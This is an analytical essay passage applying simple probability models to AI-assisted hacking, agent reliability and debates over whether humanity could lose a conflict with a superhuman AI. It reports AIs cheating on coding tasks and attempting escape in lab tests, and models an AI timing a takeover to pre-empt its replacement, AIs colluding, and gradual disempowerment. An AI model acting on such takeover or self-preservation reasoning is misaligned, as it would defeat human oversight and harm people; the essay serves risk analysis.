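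A simpler example shows why the attacker's knowledge matters. Suppose a building has ten entrances and a burglar has a 5% chance of getting through any of them. The owner reinforces nine, which cuts the chance there to 1%. A burglar who knows which entrance was left alone will try that one and still have a 5% chance, so the owner has gained nothing. If the burglar picks an entrance at random, the chance falls from 5% to 1.4%. Uneven defences can work as long as the attacker doesn't know where the gaps are.

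The owner could also add a second barrier inside the building that every intruder has to pass. If it stops 80% of them, the risk falls from 5% to 1% whichever entrance the burglar uses. Shared barriers like this force the attacker to win more rounds in a row, and they protect entrances the owner has overlooked.

### The defender's dilemma

People in computer security often say that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to find and fix them all. They call this the *defender's dilemma*. A large company may have thousands of computers and employees, and one stolen password can be enough to let someone in. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), AI models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

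But an intruder who gets in usually has more to do, such as working out how the network is arranged, gaining wider access, and finding and copying the valuable data. Any of these steps can leave traces. In 2009 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich called this the *intruder's dilemma*, because the defender needs to spot only one sign of the intruder to start responding. If each of 20 steps independently has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 88%.

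This is a good reply for organisations that watch their networks closely, but many don't. If staff follow up only one alarm in five, the chance that they investigate at least one falls from 88% to 33%. They also have to act before the intruder finishes, and someone who wants only to destroy data doesn't need to stay hidden afterwards. The defender's dilemma therefore applies fairly well to keeping intruders out, but the intruder's dilemma better describes what happens once they are inside a well-run network.

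AI affects both. Martin reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a defender's program can do serious harm by mistake, such as by disconnecting a hospital's computers, whereas criminals care much less about breaking things. In November the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, although none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. In the formula, n is rising even where p is not, so organisations with the same defences as before are less safe.

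### How long can an AI system work without failing?

An attacker who uses AI to carry out a long plan needs the AI to be reliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why models fail more often at longer tasks. If a task consists of many small parts and failing any of them ruins the whole, a model has a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. A model with a time horizon of T then completes a task of length t with probability

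0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability requires much shorter tasks. The model succeeds 90% of the time at tasks about a seventh as long as its time horizon, and 99% at tasks about a seventieth as long.

In METR's original measurements, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models reached 80% reliability only on tasks four to six times shorter than their time horizons. If the risk of failure were constant, tasks about three times shorter would be enough.

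The best model in Ord's article had a time horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. With a constant risk of failure, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 2% chance of completing a task that takes a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If the trend continued for another year, its successor would have a 66% chance.

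Ord changed his mind about the constant risk in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the risk falls as a task goes on. On that curve, the 27-hour model has about a 13% chance of completing the 160-hour task, instead of 2%. It is also less reliable at short tasks than a constant risk would imply. The longest task it could do with 99% reliability would take a person about a minute and a half, instead of 23 minutes. Ord regards such estimates as deeply uncertain, because another curve that fits the data about equally well gives a time 20 times as long as Hamilton's.

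*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves of success rate against task length can't establish whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose a model has a constant 10% risk of failure per hour on half of its tasks and a constant 50% risk on the other half. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, even though it stays the same within each task, because the tasks still going after an hour are more likely to be easy ones.

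Repeated runs of the same task are a better test of whether the risk per hour is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, since both require two hours without a failure. For the five leading models in METR's earlier data, Zhao found that two successes at a task were more likely than one success at a task twice as long. That suggests the risk rises during a task, as it would if small errors built up. Alternatively, tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately hard for AI. In METR's later data, the result depends on how METR worked out the human times.

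These tasks also differ from real attacks. Ord notes that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no interaction with other agents and put few limits on resources. A model that makes a mistake in such a task can often try again, and nobody is trying to stop it.

### A network with nobody watching

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test in which AI models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier one that a model first beat in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all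 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time.

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Its typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so 20 attempts would cost less than $3,500.

The conditions favoured the models, however. AISI had switched off their safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. With no defenders, the model was like the attacker in the bottom row of the table of retries, who loses only time when a try fails. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, so they could recover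 from setbacks. The test shows that they can get through a well-built network, but it didn't measure how often they could do so before an alert security team stopped them.

Success rates were lower in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on one set of simulated attacks was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could have a 59% chance in every scenario, in which case three independent attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 93% of the time. Or it could always succeed in 59% of the scenarios and never in the rest, in which case further attempts would add nothing.

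METR's data suggest that an AI model's repeated attempts at a task are partly correlated. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that when a model tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An attacker who fails with one AI model may therefore gain more by switching to a different model or plan than by repeating the same attempt.

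## Would a conflict between people and a superhuman AI be long or turn on a few events?

A *superhuman AI* is an AI system better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and strategy. Some researchers fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended and come into conflict with humanity. Whether it would have such goals is disputed, but this section covers only the form a conflict would take.

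Unlike coups or tennis matches, a conflict between people and a superhuman AI has no past cases to count, so people who write about it rely mainly on analogies, most commonly to chess.

### The chess argument

We can easily predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur at chess, but predicting his moves would require playing as well as he does. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* applies the same reasoning to a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect a conflict as one-sided as a game between a modern chess program and a human champion. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI.

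A prediction that the stronger side will win can be safe because that side has a modest edge in each of many rounds, or because its edge is so large that one round is enough. A side that wins 60% of rounds wins a one-round contest 60% of the time and a 41-round contest about 90% of the time. A side that wins 99% of rounds wins even a one-round contest 99% of the time. In chess, an amateur has about 40 chances per game to make a losing mistake, so Carlsen doesn't need to gain much on any particular move. But a huge edge in a single round would support the prediction equally well, so we can't infer from it how long a conflict with an AI would be.

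AISafety.info adds that the argument holds only if there are many complicated strategies to search through, which rules out tic-tac-toe. In a discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, readers disagreed about this. One compared people in the real world to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess, who has an enormous amount left to learn. Another replied that real events are so uncertain that greater intelligence helps only on average over a very long time, and might not matter in one limited struggle. In effect, the second reader thinks the smarter side would have only a small edge in each round and few rounds in which to use it.

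We also know from thousands of rated games that Carlsen is the stronger player. We have no such record of an AI fighting humanity, and even if the conflict were long, we couldn't be more confident that the AI would win than that it is the stronger side.

### Many rounds, one try

A conflict can have many rounds and still give people only one try. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, illustrates this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through. In May 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond effectively, and France fell. French and German soldiers fought many times, but France could not go back to 1929 and extend the line. Yudkowsky imagines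 an official who, before the war, wrongly expects France to get many tries because there will be many battles.

More rounds make the better side more likely to win, whereas a second try lets the loser use what it learned from losing. Some people confuse the two when they reply to Yudkowsky that a conflict with an AI would take time. France recovered its independence in 1944 only because it had allies that Germany had not defeated, and humanity as a whole would have no such allies.

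A side that can correct its mistakes has a large stake, because it can lose many rounds and recover. Yudkowsky uses Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976, as an example of how that ability can be lost. Engineers could repair its software by radio, but in November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. The spacecraft could no longer receive corrections and NASA never regained contact, so the stake went from large to zero in one round. People could similarly survive many failures of AI systems as long as they can still switch the systems off or retrain them, but might not survive a failure that takes those options away.

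In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that testing AI systems before relying on them doesn't provide the missing practice, because developers can safely test only a system that is unable to win. They compare this to choosing a dictator by giving a colleague called Bob mock power over a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

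Suppose that moving from safe tests to a system that could take over brings six unforeseen changes, and that the safeguards have an independent 90% chance of surviving each one. People need the safeguards to survive all six, and the chance of that is only 53%.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, doubts there would be such a clean break between systems that are safe to study and systems that could defeat everyone. If abilities grow in small steps, a method that controls one generation of AI may work on the next. Yudkowsky answers that gradual change does not guarantee enough time to learn, just as it didn't help France that German battalions crossed the border one after another.

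The researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, describes a series of levels of AI ability, each of which brings some risk of an irreversible disaster. The series ends when a disaster happens or when people can hand the problem to AI systems that will manage it properly. He expects work with weaker systems to reduce the risk substantially. If there are ten levels with a 5% risk at each, humanity has a 60% chance of getting through all of them. If what people learn at each level halves the risk at the next, the chance rises to 90%.

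Marks and Yudkowsky therefore agree that some failures would be final. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones, and neither has a measurement of this. In the example, this is the question of whether the risk falls by half at each level or hardly at all.

### Who chooses the moment?

If an AI could wait, it could choose when to fight, as coup plotters do. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* points out that a clever side with few resources would avoid open conflict until it had more. In many imagined wars between humans and machines, the AI attacks while it is still weak, a mistake most people in its position would avoid.

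Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They think any visible disaster would probably come from a much weaker system, and companies might respond by building a smarter one. titotal argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that such views focus too much on near-perfect AI, because flawed systems would come first and some of them might try to take over and fail.

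An AI also has reason to act early if it expects its makers to replace it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a newer system with different goals will replace it before then. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. If the risk of replacement is 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so it should wait. Warnings from failed attempts are therefore more likely if developers replace their systems often and the systems do not share goals. An AI that overestimates its chances will also tend to act too soon.

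Such a warning would itself be dangerous. If five systems each make an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would make good use of a warning. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers were able to trace the probable cause to a particular kind of wire near a leaking coolant line because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause of the COVID pandemic, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025.

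Kraus thinks the claim that humanity responds badly to shocks would need a book of its own to assess. He also finds the world in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional takeover too passive. The AI in their story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing leading models for dangerous abilities in 2026, so Kraus was right that the world would pay more attention than it does in the story. But those tests might not catch a system that was waiting for a better moment.

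*More thoughts on the human AGI war* argues that the conflict has in a sense already begun, and that people can make many moves before any AI can respond. This gives people an advantage in timing, though how much it helps depends on what those moves change.

### Starting with almost nothing

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, thinks a lone AI would have no chance against humanity. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he says even a casual chess player would beat an opponent a hundred times smarter than any person if that opponent started with only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game where players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a 30-second head start would let great human players win consistently. He compares an AI facing humanity to a player with one worker on a map already covered with enemy bases.

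*Intelligence risk and distance to endgame* makes the same point with a simpler position. Its author would expect to beat any computer with a king and rook against a lone king. A reader suggested a different game, with a board of 10,000 by 10,000 squares and rules too complicated for anyone to remember. The person starts with 80,000 pieces and the computer with five. After five turns, the person has 79,999 pieces and still feels safe, but the computer has 13 because it knows moves that duplicate pieces.

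These games differ in whether a small force can grow. In ordinary chess it can barely grow, since only a pawn that crosses the whole board becomes a stronger piece. That also limits what games in which a chess engine starts without a queen can teach us about a conflict between people and a superhuman AI. In such a conflict, money, computers and followers can all multiply, though usually with other people's cooperation.

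The gambler's ruin formula lets us quantify the disagreement. A round is any contested attempt to gain or remove one unit of the AI's resources. The AI starts with a few units and people start with 1,000. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| AI's stake at the start | AI wins 45% of rounds | AI wins 55% | AI wins 60% | AI wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never wins | 18% | 33% | 75% |
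| 2 | almost never wins | 33% | 56% | 94% |
| 5 | almost never wins | 63% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 10 | almost never wins | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The thousand units on the other side barely matter if the AI has a large edge, but if it wins fewer than half of the rounds, it will lose despite its intelligence. So Hoel must be assuming that resources largely determine who wins each round, while Yudkowsky and Soares must be assuming that skill does.

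If the AI starts with one unit and has an 80% chance of winning each round, it loses the contest a quarter of the time, and more than nine tenths of that risk falls in the first three rounds. If it survives, it needs nearly 1,700 rounds on average to take everything. Such a conflict would be long, but its outcome would depend mainly on a few events at the start.

The table also shows which early moves would help people most. Doubling their own reserve from 1,000 units to 2,000 would barely change their chance of winning the contest. If the AI wins 80% of rounds, cutting its starting stake from two units to one would raise people's chance from 6% to 25%. Also cutting the AI's chance of winning each round to 60% would raise people's chance of winning the contest to 67%.

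Resources and skill probably both matter, and their balance may change as the AI grows. Suppose the AI wins 45% of rounds while it has fewer than ten units, because people can easily cut off its supplies, and 60% once it has ten or more. It then wins the conflict about 2% of the time if it starts with one unit and about 70% of the time if it starts with ten.

Under this assumption, Hoel is right about a lone AI that has to fight for its first ten units. But a reader of his essay thought people would be more likely to give an AI control voluntarily, because they would be tempted to let a better decision-maker decide. An AI that people had put in charge of companies and public services would begin with far more than one worker. The decisive event might then be a decision to use the system widely, made years before anyone saw a conflict.

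### Many copies, shared flaws

Hoel's argument also depends on the AI being alone. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could threaten civilisation without being superhuman if they had roughly human skills, a shared aim of disempowering people, and a population about as large as humanity's. The two sides would then have similar stakes, and a small edge in each round could decide the conflict.

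Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters and thinks people often get the scale wrong. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, worked on it. One AI slightly smarter than a person should therefore not be able to outdo whole societies at inventing weapons, though a million of them might.

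However, a million copies of one model would not give a million independent results. If they share a flaw, an opponent who finds it can use it against all of them, as people did with the ring attack on KataGo. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people find such a flaw in time and win because of it. The AIs' chance of winning is then at most 70%, no matter how many copies there are or how well they do otherwise.

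Shared flaws can hurt people just as badly. Kraus notes that by the time a superhuman AI exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, many of them opposed to any one system taking over. If ten of them independently check a plan for danger and each has a 20% chance of missing it, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times, but if they are copies that make identical mistakes, all ten will miss it 20% of the time.

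Yudkowsky and Soares also object that people would get only one try at having AIs police one another, and they expect the AIs to cooperate and leave people out. Kraus replies that it may be enough to align most of the AIs imperfectly. An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. If the AIs have different goals and can't trust one another, a plot among them is harder to sustain, and people have more chances to stop it. But if they were all trained by the same methods, they may go wrong together.

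Kraus also thinks the book's story passes too easily over the obstacles a takeover would face. People could add protection at each one. If there were ten independent obstacles and the AI had a 90% chance of overcoming each, it would have a 35% chance of overcoming all ten. If better security lowered the chance at each to 80%, the chance of overcoming all ten would fall to 11%. Better security would help less if the AI could retry after a failure or choose a plan with fewer obstacles.

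### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect people to have AI tools for programming, engineering and defence, so a rebellious AI could outdo them only at planning over years. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a great advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Barak and Edelman's reason is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but not the weather on a day next year, because small errors grow until nobody can predict anything useful. They think business and politics are similar. They cite Swedish army tests in which future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored 1.2 above. If long-range planning depended mainly on intelligence,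 we would expect the executives to be among the very top scorers.

The Swedish figures are suggestive, but they cover only the range of human ability, and many clever people don't want to run a company. Grace makes a similar argument from incomes and elections. She also rejects the common reply that people are too alike in ability for such comparisons to mean much. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

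A rebellious AI might not need to predict events far ahead. A comment on the website Understanding AI compares it to the control systems in a nuclear fusion reactor. The hot gas in the reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but the control systems keep it in place by correcting it continually. They react so quickly that they can work with poor predictions. A reader of Hoel's essay adds that a plan doesn't need a weather forecast if it works in any weather.

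A fast AI could also make many moves before people made one, because the sides in a real conflict don't take turns as chess players do. Hoel replies that an AI may think a hundred times faster, but the contest itself does not speed up. This is a good answer for anything that involves building factories or moving armies, but not for contests inside computers.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right that the AI's edge would be small, its effect depends on the number of rounds. A side with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent rounds wins the majority about 98% of the time. But if the conflict were decided by 21 major strategic decisions, and the AI had a 55% chance of doing better in each, it would win only about 68% of the time. Their argument is therefore strongest for a conflict with few rounds, contrary to the usual view that people would be safer in a long one.

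Chess offers some evidence that the human partner eventually stops being useful. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a chess program could beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But such teams seem to have had no major tournament since programs improved sharply in the late 2010s, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything. Barak and Edelman answer that chess is far more predictable than real life.

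AI's ability to plan over long periods is also growing. METR's estimate of 27 hours for the best public models (see the previous section) is far shorter than a strategy that takes years. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in under two years. However, METR's tasks don't include an opponent trying to spoil the plan.

### Losing a little at a time

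AI could also gain control without fighting for it. Grace distinguishes a rapid route, in which an AI destroys or overpowers humanity, from a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate wealth and influence because they are better at getting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that the gradual route doesn't require an AI that wants power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to listen to people, and people have fewer ways to change course.

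Each round on this route is a decision by people to let an AI do something a person used to do. Nobody has to win every round.

The second illustrative calculation, again with invented figures, treats the conflict as a long series of small gains. Each decision moves one unit of influence to AI systems or returns one to people, and people lose the ability to reverse the process once the AIs have gained 40 units. If 55% of decisions go in the AIs' favour, they reach that point after 400 decisions on average. Reversing one early decision that favoured the AIs would delay this by only about 20 decisions.

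People may notice the trend and change the rules so that only 45% of later decisions favour AI. The result then depends on when they change the rules.

| Units AI has gained when people change the rules | Chance that it still reaches 40 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 35 | 37% |
| 39 | 82% |

If they lowered the figure only to 50%, the AIs would still reach 40 units eventually, though it could take a very long time.

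In the earlier calculation, an AI with a small stake faced most of its risk in the first few rounds. Here the early rounds matter little, and the danger to people grows as the limit approaches. A long process gives people time to act, but they may not see the need. After 100 decisions the AIs have gained 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so roughly one time in six they have made no net gain. People also don't know where the limit is.

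The decisions would not be independent either. A company that replaces its staff with AI can cut its prices, which pushes its competitors to replace their staff too. If each gain makes the next one easier, the series behaves more like a Lanchester battle than a tennis match, and a late change of rules achieves less than the table suggests.

A slow process can also end suddenly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a world that relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war or natural disaster might make a few of them behave unexpectedly, which would disturb others until the failure spread everywhere. Almost all the rounds in his account are small and gradual, but the last is decisive because the systems share a weakness.

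*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows the same pattern in one of its two endings. AI systems take over research, win their makers' trust and run more and more of the economy, and they kill humanity only when they no longer need it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, there would be less time during the gradual stage to notice a trend and respond.

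Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that useful inventions take decades to spread through an economy because organisations have to change how they work, and that rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people many more rounds to find and correct problems. However, adoption could be slow on average and still be fast in a few important places, such as AI research itself.

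Grace thinks several other forces would slow the process. AI systems may have no right to own property, their earnings may go to their owners, and people may prefer a less capable system that they can trust. She notes that corporations already pursue their own goals with far more power than any individual, and that societies mostly keep them under control. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime, and this restraint weakens as AI replaces the staff.

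### Which assumptions can anyone test?

The positions below differ on what counts as a round and on which side has to be lucky every time. The descriptions are partly interpretation, since few of the writers put their views in these terms.

| Position | A round | Stakes | Who must win every round | Who chooses the moment | Are results linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An attempt by AI to take control | People cannot afford one final loss | People | The AI | Strongly, through shared training methods |
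| Hoel | An open fight over resources | The AI has almost nothing, people almost everything | The AI, at first | The AI, but waiting gains it little | Yes, since the side with more resources keeps winning |
| Barak and Edelman | A long-range decision | Large on both sides | Nobody | Both sides | Partly, through chance events that affect everyone |
| Kulveit and colleagues | A decision to replace a person with AI | People's stake is large but shrinking | Nobody | People | Strongly, through competition |
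| Narayanan and Kapoor | The adoption of AI in one industry | People's stake is large | Nobody | People | Weakly, since industries change at different speeds |

The British hacking test described earlier provides evidence on some of these assumptions. It shows that AI is already highly skilled in at least one kind of contest. But the test used an undefended network, and the AI's advantage may be much smaller against an opponent that reacts.

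We also know from KataGo and from METR's repeated runs of the same tasks that copies of a model tend to fail together. But we can't infer from either case whether different companies' models would share the flaws that matter in a conflict.

Weaker AI systems have already cheated on programming problems and tried to escape in laboratory tests, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who acknowledge that the escape attempts were rare and took place in contrived situations. These cases support titotal's expectation that imperfect systems will reveal problems early. They also fit Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that people get used to each warning and ignore the next.

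No experiment has established whether skill or resources would matter more in each round of a real conflict, or whether an AI could build up a large stake before people noticed. The hardest assumption to test is that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, because the final test would be the conflict that people want to avoid.

Games could at least narrow down how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* suggested running similar experiments in StarCraft, where a small force can grow. Researchers could train a program to play from behind, give its human opponents larger and larger head starts, and record when it begins to lose. Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for the humans to win.
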